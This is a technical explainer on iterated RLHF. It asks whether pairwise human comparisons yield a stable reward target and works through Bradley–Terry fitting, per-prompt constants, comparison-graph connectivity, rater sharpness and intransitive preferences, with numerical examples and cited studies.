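# Whether pairwise human comparisons of current model samples define a fixed reward target

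## How comparisons become a reward, and what a fixed target would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request, but most people can look at two answers and pick the one they like better. RLHF converts many such choices into a numerical score, then trains the model to give answers that score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed the method on Atari games and simulated robots, with contractors comparing video clips one or two seconds long. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to pretrained language models, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues,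 2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT.

Developers often run the procedure more than once. The improved model writes new answers, people compare them, and the developer fits a new score and trains again. Whether these cycles move closer to a single target, what people prefer, depends on what would have to stay the same from one cycle to the next. There are at least three candidates.

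### One round of training

A round starts with a prompt, such as a Reddit post to summarise. Researchers call the language model in training the *policy*, because they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The developer samples two responses from the policy, and a rater picks one. The format varies between studies. Ziegler and colleagues had raters choose the best of four responses. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank four to nine responses and counted every pair in a ranking as a comparison, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers talk with the model and choose between two replies at each turn.

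Next the developer trains a *reward model* on these choices. This is typically a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It takes a prompt and one response and scores that response on its own, although the raters only judged each response against whichever response was shown beside it.

The policy then writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The developer can then draw fresh samples from the changed policy and begin the next round. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model and optimising the policy as three steps that a developer can repeat.

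### From choices to scores

To get from pairs to single scores one needs an assumption about how the two relate. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the idea that each item $i$ has a positive latent strength $p_i$, and that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into a statement about scores. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$,

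$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y \succ y'$ means that the rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference in scores. If the scores are equal, the rater has a 50% chance of preferring either sample. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring sample a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Bai and colleagues equate one unit of reward to about 174 Elo points.

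The developer fits the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means looking for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected, the loss to minimise over the dataset $D$ is

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose 100 raters see the same pair and 73 choose the first response. If a reward model scores that response 1 point higher than the second, its loss is 0.31 for each rater who chose the first and 1.31 for each who chose the second. Widening the gap would lower the loss on the 73 but raise it on the 27, and the average loss is lowest very near a gap of 1. With enough raters per pair, the fitted gap is the choice frequency expressed as log-odds.

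Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the formula's result, so comparisons determine only differences in reward, not its level. Developers set the level by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shift the scores so that answers written by their labelers average zero. Ziegler and colleagues both shift and rescale them, so that the scores of responses from the original language model have mean 0 and variance 1.

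### Training against the score

A policy that simply chased the highest score could drift into text unlike anything the raters ever saw, where the reward model's numbers mean little. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. In the notation of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the training objective is

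$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's own responses over the set of prompts $\mathcal{D}$. The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over those responses of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Bai and colleagues, however, used a coefficient of 0.001 and thought the term might be unnecessary.

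The best policy under this objective has an exact form, which Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, state as

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, their rewards differ by 1 and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy produces the better one 73% of the time. Halve $\beta$ and the figure is 88%. A constant added to all rewards for a prompt cancels through $Z(x)$, so the missing level does no harm. The size of the gaps relative to $\beta$ does matter: if every gap doubles and $\beta$ stays put, the optimal policy changes even though the reward model ranks every response as before.

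### Labels collected once and labels collected again

In offline training, the developer collects all the comparisons before reinforcement learning begins. In iterated training, the developer goes back to the raters with responses from the newer policy. The labels used in the literature can be misleading. Stiennon and colleagues call their procedure "offline", although they alternated between sending out large batches of comparisons and retraining on everything gathered so far. Bai and colleagues call theirs "online" and note that the usage is unconventional, since they trained a new model at each iteration instead of continuing with the old one.

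Labels are collected throughout training because a reward model fitted to an early policy can fail on a later one. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the game Pong, where an agent trained on labels collected only at the start sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues compared collecting labels only at the start with collecting them throughout training on language tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the policy trained with continuing label collection 71% of the time. For continuing a passage in a positive tone, the two policies tied at 50%.

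The amount of iteration in real training varies. Ouyang and colleagues write that their fitting and optimising steps "can be iterated continuously", but most of their comparisons came from policies that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues refreshed their models roughly weekly for about five weeks, adding 22,000 comparisons to a larger existing set. Lambert says that a typical commercial contract for preference data runs about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and that practitioners assume the best data comes from the current family of models.

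Developers who collect comparisons in rounds generally pool them, fitting one reward model to the old and new comparisons together. Pooling treats choices from week one and week five as noisy readings of the same scores. If those scores have changed in between, the fit averages over the change without revealing it.

### Three meanings of "fixed"

Christiano and colleagues noted that the learned reward "may be non-stationary" and chose reinforcement learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward. But in many of their experiments, a program generated the comparisons from the game's true score. That score was fixed, so only the estimate of it changed. With human raters, more than the estimate can change.

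Choices are *stable* if raters would give the same choice probabilities for the same pair in every round. One could test this by showing raters the same prompt and two responses in the first round and again in the fifth, then checking whether the same share pick the first response. The result depends on the raters' judgments, their instructions and who is doing the rating.

*Stable fit* means that, with the raters held constant, the fitted reward would be the same whichever responses the developer sampled. Suppose the developer fits one reward model to unlimited comparisons of responses from an early policy, and another to unlimited comparisons of responses from a late one. With unlimited data, chance plays no part, so if the models disagree on the score gaps between responses that both policies produce, the disagreement comes from the choice of samples.

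A target has a *stable winner* if the same policy would come out best even when the scores change. A developer may not care about the scores as long as training ends with that policy.

A yes to any one of these leaves the others open.

Even when raters' choices never change, the fitted reward can depend on which responses the policy produces. Suppose raters pick response A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and C over A 80% of the time. This can happen if, for example, each response is strong on a different quality. If the policy produces only A and B, the fitted reward for A is 1.39 higher than for B. If it produces all three equally often, the gap is zero, because each response wins half its comparisons overall. The highest-scoring response also depends on the samples. It is A when they contain only A and B, B when they contain only B and C, and C when they contain only C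 and A. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) studies raters with fixed preferences that may not reflect any underlying reward, and cites evidence that human preferences are sometimes circular. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the fitted reward depends on the samples whenever no set of scores reproduces the raters' probabilities.

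Now suppose the fit is stable but the raters change. In round one, they prefer a long, thorough answer to a short one 73% of the time. By round five, they have read hundreds of long answers, grown tired of them, and prefer the short one 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model could hold perfectly within each round, so that every choice of samples gives the same scores. Between the two rounds, though, the long answer's score minus the short one's goes from +1 to −1. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, the optimal policy goes from 73% long answers to 27%. This is a *criterion change*, meaning that what the raters value has changed enough to reverse their choice between the same two responses.

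The top-ranked response can also stay the same while the scores change. Suppose raters pick A over B, A over C and B over C, each 90% of the time. Comparisons of A with B alone give a score gap of 2.20 between them, whereas equal numbers of all three pairs give 1.63, because no set of scores can fit 90% for all three pairs. Suppose too that *choice sharpness*, the degree to which a given difference in quality sways raters, falls in a later round, and all three figures drop to 75%. A developer choosing between a policy that always answers A, one that always answers B and one that always answers C would choose the first in every case.

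Even there, the agreement depends on what "best" means. Consider the penalised objective with $\beta = 1$, a reference policy that produces A and B equally often, and comparisons only of A with B. The 90% raters then lead to a policy that produces A nine times as often as B, and the 75% raters to one that produces A three times as often. Rescaling rewards to a fixed variance, as Ziegler and colleagues do, would cancel a uniform change of scale like this one, but shifting the average to zero, as Ouyang and colleagues do, would not.

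### Which evidence bears on which question

No theorem can establish that raters' choices are stable, and the formal work mostly assumes that they are. Dong and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both define a "preference oracle", a function that takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a rater prefers the first. Its inputs don't include the round or anything the rater read beforehand. Evidence of stability has to come from experiments that vary the quality of the surrounding material and test whether raters' judgements shift, and most directly from *anchor pairs*, which are pairs of responses that raters judge unchanged in more than one round.

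Stable fit is largely a mathematical matter, since one can derive from the choice probabilities whether different samples lead to the same scores. Mathematics alone can't establish whether human choices meet the required conditions, or how far a real network with limited data falls short of the ideal fit. Simulations help measure that shortfall, because the experimenter sets the simulated labeller's preferences and so knows the right answer in advance.

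Simulations can also identify the true winner, for the same reason. For human raters, the closest equivalent is the record of production training, where raters compare policies from successive rounds. Those records show whether people prefer the newer policy, but a developer typically changes several things between rounds. Bai and colleagues caution that their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and that its quality probably improved. If a reward model fitted in week five differs from one fitted in week one, the cause could be the responses, the raters or both, and distinguishing these causes requires pairs that appear in both weeks.

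## Mathematical results when the Bradley–Terry model holds

Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the same scores in every round, and the developer can collect as many of their choices as needed. These assumptions remove sampling error, inconsistent preferences and changing raters as sources of ambiguity. Whether the choices determine a single reward still depends on which pairs the raters saw.

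### The free constant

Choices determine the gaps between scores but not their overall level. Because raters normally compare responses to the same prompt, a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt without changing the predicted choices. A reward model could score every answer to a tax question 10 points above every poem, and this would be consistent with any choices between two poems or between two tax answers.

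Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $\delta(x)$. Equivalent rewards have identical Bradley–Terry losses. They also have the same optimal policy under the penalised objective, because $\delta(x)$ raises every policy's average reward for a prompt by the same amount. For example, adding 10 points to every answer to a tax prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, because the user picks the prompt.

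The exact gradient of the average reward doesn't depend on the constant either. For a single prompt, Wu and colleagues rewrite it as

$$\sum_{y_1,\,y_2}\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\,\pi(y_2)\,\nabla\pi(y_1),$$

where any constant cancels inside the bracket. Practical algorithms only estimate this gradient from samples, and there the constant can get in. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues used, subtracts a baseline from each reward to reduce noise. The baseline is a second network's estimate of the average reward for the prompt. PPO makes a response more likely if its reward exceeds the baseline and less likely if it falls short.

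Suppose a policy gives a good answer with reward 1 and a bad answer with reward 0, each half the time, and the baseline is 0.5. The rewards differ from the baseline by +0.5 and −0.5, so PPO favours the good answer. Adding 10 to both rewards without changing the baseline makes the differences 10.5 and 9.5, so PPO raises the probability of whichever answer it sampled. The extra 10 averages out over enough samples, but training batches are finite and PPO clips large changes in probability, so the original and shifted rewards can produce different training runs until the baseline adjusts. Wu and colleagues prove that PPO makes different updates for equivalent rewards given the same initial baseline. Their algorithm, P3O, samples two responses per prompt and uses only the difference in reward, so it makes the same updates for equivalent rewards.

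It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both initialise the baseline network from the reward model. If the reward model adds 10 points to every response to a prompt, the baseline probably starts with a similar offset, in which case the theorem's condition doesn't hold. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4, as judge, preferred P3O's responses to PPO's 57.0% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. But P3O also drops the baseline network and treats a whole response as one action, whereas PPO treats each token as an action, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the constant.

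Setting a conventional level for the scores, as Ouyang and colleagues do with their labelers' answers, doesn't remove the constants for individual prompts. Stiennon and colleagues shift their scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset average zero. This subtracts the same number from every score, so the human summaries of two posts could still score +3 and −3. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports that its reward model's scores fluctuated widely during training, and adds a loss term that imposes a zero-mean Gaussian prior on them, which amounts to penalizing squared scores. For a given gap between two responses, the penalty is smallest when their scores are symmetric around zero, so it also sets the level for each prompt. Unlike a shift, it shrinks the gaps slightly.

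Raters could determine the constants if they compared responses to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, find no theoretical reason against this. They trained reward models on 40,000 same-prompt or 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons and used each model to pick the best of 500 responses. Training on cross-prompt comparisons led to better picks, especially when responses to the same prompt were very similar. But their annotators were reward models, which already place any two responses on one scale, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can judge consistently that a poem is better than a tax answer. The penalised objective doesn't require such judgements.

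### When the samples don't connect

A free constant is harmless as long as all responses to a prompt share it. Suppose the policy produces responses $a$ and $b$ to a prompt in round one, and raters prefer $b$ 73% of the time. In round two, the changed policy produces $c$ and $d$ for the same prompt, and raters prefer $d$ 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap in each round is 1. The scores (0, 1, 1, 2) for $(a, b, c, d)$ fit these choices perfectly, but so do (0, 1, 5, 6) and (0, 1, −4, −3), because no comparison links the two rounds.

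The optimal policies are very different, even with the same $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that produces all four responses equally often:

| Scores of *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Optimal policy's share of *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 2 | 7%, 20%, 20%, 53% |
| 0, 1, 5, 6 | 0.2%, 0.5%, 27%, 73% |
| 0, 1, −4, −3 | 26%, 72%, 0.5%, 1% |

Even the best response is undetermined, since it is $d$ in the top two rows and $b$ in the bottom one. Comparing one more pair removes the ambiguity. If raters compare $b$ with $c$ and pick $c$ 62% of the time, then $c$ scores 0.5 above $b$, the scores must be (0, 1, 1.5, 2.5) up to a shared constant, and the optimal shares are 5%, 13%, 22% and 60%.

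The *comparison graph* for a prompt has a point for each response and a line between any two responses that raters compared. If a path connects two responses, the difference between their scores is the sum of the score differences along the path. If the graph has separate pieces, each piece has its own free additive constant, which more comparisons within the pieces cannot remove.

With a finite number of choices the requirement is stricter. If all 20 raters pick $d$ over $c$, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their scores widens, so no finite gap fits best. In 1957, L. R. Ford Jr gave the classical condition for a finite best fit, which is that however the responses are divided into two groups, each group must contain a response that has beaten one in the other. Sun and colleagues cite Ford on when there are enough comparisons to recover the scores.

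Iterated training can easily disconnect the comparison graph, because a policy that has changed a lot may never again produce what it produced before. Stiennon and colleagues guarded against this, perhaps unintentionally, by drawing the summaries for comparison from the current policy, the initial policy, the original human summaries and several baselines, so old and new samples could be linked. In Ouyang and colleagues' work, each ranking connects all the responses a labeler sees for a prompt, between four and nine, but it connects them to responses from another round only if the developer includes some.

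Directly comparing two responses with very different rewards gives an imprecise estimate of the gap between them. If a late response scores 6 above an early one, raters prefer it 99.8% of the time, and only one or two of 600 raters would be expected to choose the early one. The usual large-sample formula gives the estimated gap a standard error of 0.82. Adding two intermediate responses, so that neighboring responses differ by 2, would let the developer split the 600 choices over three comparisons and reduce the standard error to 0.38. Sun and colleagues also recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward, because their bound on the error in a reward gap contains a factor that grows without limit as choice probabilities approach 0 or 1.

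### Links through a neural network

Most preference datasets have a disconnected comparison graph. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people choose between answers from different language models. Its 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per model. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons, but estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons.

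Reward models work anyway because they use one network to score all responses instead of estimating each score separately. The network turns a prompt and response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text, and computes the score from that. Two responses that no rater compared still get related scores if their embeddings share features.

In the four-response example, suppose the score depends only on how many relevant facts a response contains, and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ contain 0, 2, 3 and 5. Raters prefer $b$ to $a$ by a gap of 1, so each fact is worth 0.5. That value also accounts for the gap between $c$ and $d$, and it puts $c$ 0.5 above $b$. The reward model therefore assigns the scores (0, 1, 1.5, 2.5), although nobody compared $b$ with $c$.

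Suppose that between the rounds the policy learned to use headings, so $c$ and $d$ have them and $a$ and $b$ don't. If headings are worth $v$, the scores are $(0,\,1,\,1.5+v,\,2.5+v)$. Neither comparison pairs a response with headings against one without, so the choices don't constrain $v$. The scores are $(0,\,1,\,1,\,2)$ if $v=-0.5$ and $(0,\,1,\,5,\,6)$ if $v=3.5$. A simple linear model that starts with $v$ at zero would leave it there, whatever raters think of headings. In a deep network, the value would depend on pretraining, the starting weights and which other features headings resemble. Comparisons on another prompt could help if only one of the responses has headings, since the network uses the same features for all prompts.

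Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a network trained on the Bradley–Terry loss recovers the true reward up to a constant over a large part of the embedding space. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of a fixed, known embedding, that choice probabilities are rarely close to 0 or 1, and that training gets near the lowest possible loss. The guarantee applies to pairs like those in the training data, so it doesn't cover a later policy whose responses look different.

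The theorem also describes only the limit as the number of comparisons grows, and getting close to that limit may take an enormous amount of data. The error bound contains a factor that shrinks like $n^{-k/(k+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the embedding, and $k$ is larger for smoother rewards. With $k=4$ and 2,048 dimensions, halving that factor would take $2^{513}$ times as much data. Real reward models learn much faster than this, presumably because far fewer features matter to raters than the embedding has dimensions, but in that case the theorem doesn't explain their success.

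### Measuring how well the samples connect

Between fully connected and disconnected samples lies a range that Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, capture in a single number. Take any two score functions $f$ and $g$ that the reward model could represent, and write $\Delta f$ for the gap that $f$ assigns to a pair of responses. The connectivity is

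$$\lambda=\inf_{f,\,g}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_Q\,[\,f-g\,]}.$$

The numerator measures how much the two functions disagree about the pairs that raters compared. The denominator measures how much they disagree, apart from a constant for each prompt, on responses drawn from $Q$, the distribution of responses the developer cares about. If two functions agree on every compared pair but differ elsewhere, $\lambda$ is zero.

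This is the case for (0, 1, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 5, 6) before anyone compares $b$ with $c$. The numerator is 0 and, if all four responses matter equally, the denominator is 4. If raters then compare the pairs $ab$, $bc$ and $cd$ equally often, and each response's score is a separate free parameter, $\lambda$ rises to 0.78. If only one comparison in 100 is between $b$ and $c$, $\lambda$ is 0.04. Pukdee and colleagues' theorem gives a bound on the squared error of the gaps that is proportional to $1/\lambda$, so comparing $b$ with $c$ this rarely makes the bound about 20 times looser.

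They tested the idea on 16 artificial items with known true scores between −1 and 1. They kept the scores fixed and varied how the losing response was drawn, from mostly weak responses to mostly strong ones, while adjusting the distribution of winners so that the Bradley–Terry model held exactly. Accuracy was the share of pairs that the fitted scores put in the right order. Both extremes led to low connectivity, which reliably went with low accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy. The connectivity measure describes the worst case over all functions that the network could represent, and the true function may be easier to learn than the worst case.

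Pukdee and colleagues then trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public preference dataset. Each model was a linear layer on top of the fixed embeddings of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four models on responses from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average fitted gap | Connectivity to test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
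| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Connectivity helps explain why SHP beats HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF despite its smaller gaps. It doesn't explain why UltraFeedback beats SHP, a result that Pukdee and colleagues attribute to UltraFeedback's larger gaps. Connectivity also doesn't separate HH-RLHF from PKU-SafeRLHF. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity and slightly larger gaps, but its accuracy is no higher, and the 0.8-point difference is within the noise.

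Other factors could also explain the pattern. UltraFeedback was both a training set and the source of the test. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, so their raters may have valued different things, a difference that more links would not remove. The test's correct answers came from another reward model, not from people. With only four datasets, the experiment can't separate the effect of connectivity from the effects of these other factors.

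### Choice noise as the unit of the scale

The gaps themselves need interpreting, because a reward has no natural unit. In a longer version of their paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Sun and colleagues derive the model from noisy judgement. A rater perceives each response's quality $q$ with some random error and picks the one that seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution with scale $b$ (a bell-like curve with one longer tail), the rater picks $y$ over $y'$ with probability

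$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{q-q'}{b}\right)=\sigma\big(s\,(q-q')\big),\qquad s=\frac{1}{b},$$

where $s$ is the choice sharpness. The fitted reward gap is $s(q-q')$, and the choices determine only this product. A reward gap of 1 means that the difference in quality equals the noise scale $b$.

If sharpness halves, a response that used to win 88% of the time wins 73%, and one that used to win 73% wins 62%. A reward model trained on these choices learns reward gaps half as large, as if the responses had become more alike. Under the penalised objective, halving every gap has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the policy stays closer to its reference.

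Mixing rounds makes this worse, because the gaps no longer shrink by the same factor. Let the true qualities of $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 0, 1 and 2, and let raters' sharpness fall from 1 to 0.5 between rounds. Raters prefer $b$ to $a$ 73% of the time in round one, and $c$ to $b$ 62% of the time in round two. The pooled fit is (0, 1, 1.5), which reproduces both choice probabilities but understates the later improvement by half. Raters with constant sharpness would produce the same probabilities if $c$ were only 0.5 better than $b$. The comparisons connect all three samples, but distinguishing these two cases would require something more, such as having raters judge the same pair in both rounds.

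Agreement between raters is ambiguous in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group of labelers 77.3%. If every pair had the same gap, those rates would correspond to gaps of about 1.6 and 1.9. The separate group may have been sharper, or it may have had easier pairs. Sun and colleagues consider the case where response qualities follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The share of choices that favour the truly better response then depends only on $s^2\sigma_x^2$. The share is 67% when this product is 1. Doubling either the sharpness $s$ or the standard deviation $\sigma_x$ raises the product to 4 and the share to 78%.

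Noise affects the ranking much less than the reward gaps. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) studies comparative judgement in education, where assessors rank essays by comparing them in pairs. In its simulations with moderate noise, replacing 30% of the outcomes with coin tosses had little effect on the ranking. The same replacement would shrink reward gaps of 1 and 2 to 0.67 and 1.19. That may be acceptable to a developer who only wants the top-ranked response, but it changes the optimal policy for one who trains against the reward with a fixed $\beta$.

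Sharpness also limits what better sampling can achieve. Pukdee and colleagues multiplied the true scores in their simulation by various factors, which is mathematically the same as changing sharpness, and then chose comparisons to maximise connectivity. Maximising connectivity improved accuracy only when the gaps between scores were large, because noise in the choices limited accuracy when the gaps were small.

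### Changing the samples without changing the target

With sharpness constant and the samples connected, the fit doesn't depend on how often the policy produces each response. The loss is a weighted sum over pairs, with each pair's weight given by how often it occurs, and each pair's term is lowest when the score gap equals the log-odds of the raters' choices. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, one set of scores minimises every term at once, so changing the weights can't move the minimum. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the best fit then reproduces the raters' probabilities on the pairs compared, provided the reward model can represent the true scores. (When no scores reproduce the probabilities, the fit is a compromise between pairs, a projection whose position depends on the weights.)

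The *sampling distribution*, from which the compared responses are drawn, still affects precision. For example, if three responses have true scores 0, 1 and 2, and 900 of 1,000 choices are between the lower two and 100 between the upper two, the estimates of both gaps centre on 1, with standard errors of about 0.08 and 0.23 respectively. Reversing the proportions swaps the standard errors, but the estimates still centre on 1. A real network can need a lot of data to get close to the true scores. In the simulation by Pukdee and colleagues with 16 items, the typical error in the scores fell from 0.24 with 128 comparisons to 0.10 with 131,072.

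In iterated training, the choices in one round influence which responses the policy produces in the next, but many statistical results assume that the pairs don't depend on earlier outcomes. Jayasinghe and colleagues drop that assumption. They consider a fixed list of items with fixed scores and allow any rule for picking the next pair, including rules that use all previous choices. The estimates converge to the true scores under any rule that gives every pair a positive share of the comparisons in the long run. If those shares also converge, they determine how much uncertainty remains after a given number of choices.

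With finitely many comparisons, however, a ranking may look more certain than it is. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite a warning from educational assessment that choosing pairs adaptively inflates the usual measures of reliability. Their condition is also hard to meet in RLHF, because each round adds responses to the list and the new policy rarely produces the old ones. They meet it by having the selection rule pick some pairs at random, but a developer training a language model would have to keep putting earlier responses back into the comparisons.

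## Mathematical results when the Bradley–Terry model fails

When the Bradley–Terry model fails, no set of scores can match all the choice probabilities. Any fit therefore gets some pairs wrong, and the size of each error depends on what the policy produces, even if no rater's answer to any comparison would change between rounds.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a prompt, A, B and C. Of the raters, 60% rank them A, B, C from best to worst, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 10% rank them C, B, A. Each rater always picks whichever of two answers they rank higher. So 60% of the raters pick A over B, 90% pick B over C, and 60% pick A over C.

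No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these figures. A 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 and a 90% preference to a gap of 2.20. These gaps add up to put A about 2.6 above C, so raters would have to prefer A to C 93% of the time, but they do so only 60% of the time.

If the policy produces the three answers equally often, the best-fitting scores for A, B and C are about 1.03, 1.17 and 0, so B leads. If it produces A and B 45% of the time each and C only 10%, the scores are about 1.23, 0.98 and 0, so A leads. No rater has changed their mind. The fitted probabilities show where the errors went:

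| Pair | Raters' choices | Fit, equal shares | Fit, C at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 46% | 56% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% | 77% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% | 73% |

### The fit reproduces mean win rates

A response's *mean win rate* is the probability that a rater prefers it to a response drawn at random from the sampling distribution $\mu$. For a single prompt,

$$w_\mu(y)=\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,P(y\succ y'),$$

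where a response counts as beating itself half the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that the fitted scores always reproduce these mean win rates, whether or not they reproduce the individual choice probabilities.

The proof takes one derivative. Write $\hat P(y\succ y')=\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$ for the fitted probability. With unlimited data, the loss is

$$L(r)=-\sum_{y,\,y'}\mu(y)\,\mu(y')\,P(y\succ y')\,\log\hat P(y\succ y').$$

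Now raise the score of one response, $z$, slightly. Only the pairs that contain $z$ matter. Against an opponent $y'$, $z$ wins with probability $P(z\succ y')$, and the log-likelihood of a win rises at the rate $1-\hat P(z\succ y')$. It loses the rest of the time, and the log-likelihood of a loss falls at the rate $\hat P(z\succ y')$. The net effect is $P(1-\hat P)-(1-P)\hat P$, which simplifies to $P-\hat P$. Adding up over opponents gives

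$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(z)}=-\mu(z)\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\big[P(z\succ y')-\hat P(z\succ y')\big].$$

At the best fit, this derivative is zero for every response. If the policy ever produces $z$, then $\mu(z)>0$, so the sum must be zero and the true and fitted mean win rates of $z$ are equal.

The errors for a single response therefore cancel. With equal shares, the fit understates A's chances against B by 14 points and overstates them against C by 14 points. A higher score also always means a higher fitted win rate against the same opponents, so the fit ranks responses by mean win rate. With equal shares, the mean win rates of A, B and C are 0.567, 0.600 and 0.333, so B ranks first. With C at 10%, they are 0.555, 0.495 and 0.275, so A ranks first.

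Answer A's win rate is 10 percentage points higher than answer B's against opponents A and B, but 30 points lower against C. If C's share of the samples is $c$, A's mean win rate exceeds B's by $0.1(1-c)-0.3c$, so A leads when $c$ is below 25% and loses the lead to B above that.

Ordinary training can push C's share below 25%. Suppose the starting policy and the reference policy both produce the three answers equally often, and $\beta=1$. The optimal policy for the first round's scores produces A 40% of the time, B 46% and C 14%. A reward fitted only to that policy's samples puts A ahead of B by about 0.18. If the developer keeps the same reference policy, C never returns to 25%, so A stays ahead in later rounds. The leader changes only once, between the first and second rounds, because training has made a weak answer rarer.

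Pooling data doesn't remove the dependence. If the developer combines equal numbers of comparisons from the two sampling distributions in the table, the scores are about 1.15, 1.05 and 0, which match neither fit.

### Other samples, other scores

The example is an instance of a general theorem. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* shows that if the best fit under some sampling distribution gets even one pair wrong, another distribution over the same responses leads to different score gaps.

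Suppose the fit under $\mu$ is wrong about the pair $y, y'$. Build a new distribution $\mu'$ by halving the probability of every response except $y'$ and giving $y'$ the rest. For any set of choice probabilities, the mean win rate of $y$ under $\mu'$ is then half its old value plus a positive multiple of $P(y\succ y')$. The old fit agrees with the raters on the old mean win rate but disagrees with them on $P(y\succ y')$, so it gives $y$ the wrong mean win rate under $\mu'$. The new fit must give the right one. The two fits therefore disagree about the gap between $y$ and at least one other response. (The theorem as stated claims a little more, that the gap between $y$ and $y'$ itself changes, but the proof doesn't establish that.)

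In the three-response example with equal shares, the fit is wrong about A and B. If the shares of A and C are halved and B's is doubled, C's share falls to 17% and the fit ranks A first. In general, though, the theorem guarantees only that some gap changes, not how much it changes or that a different response will rank first.

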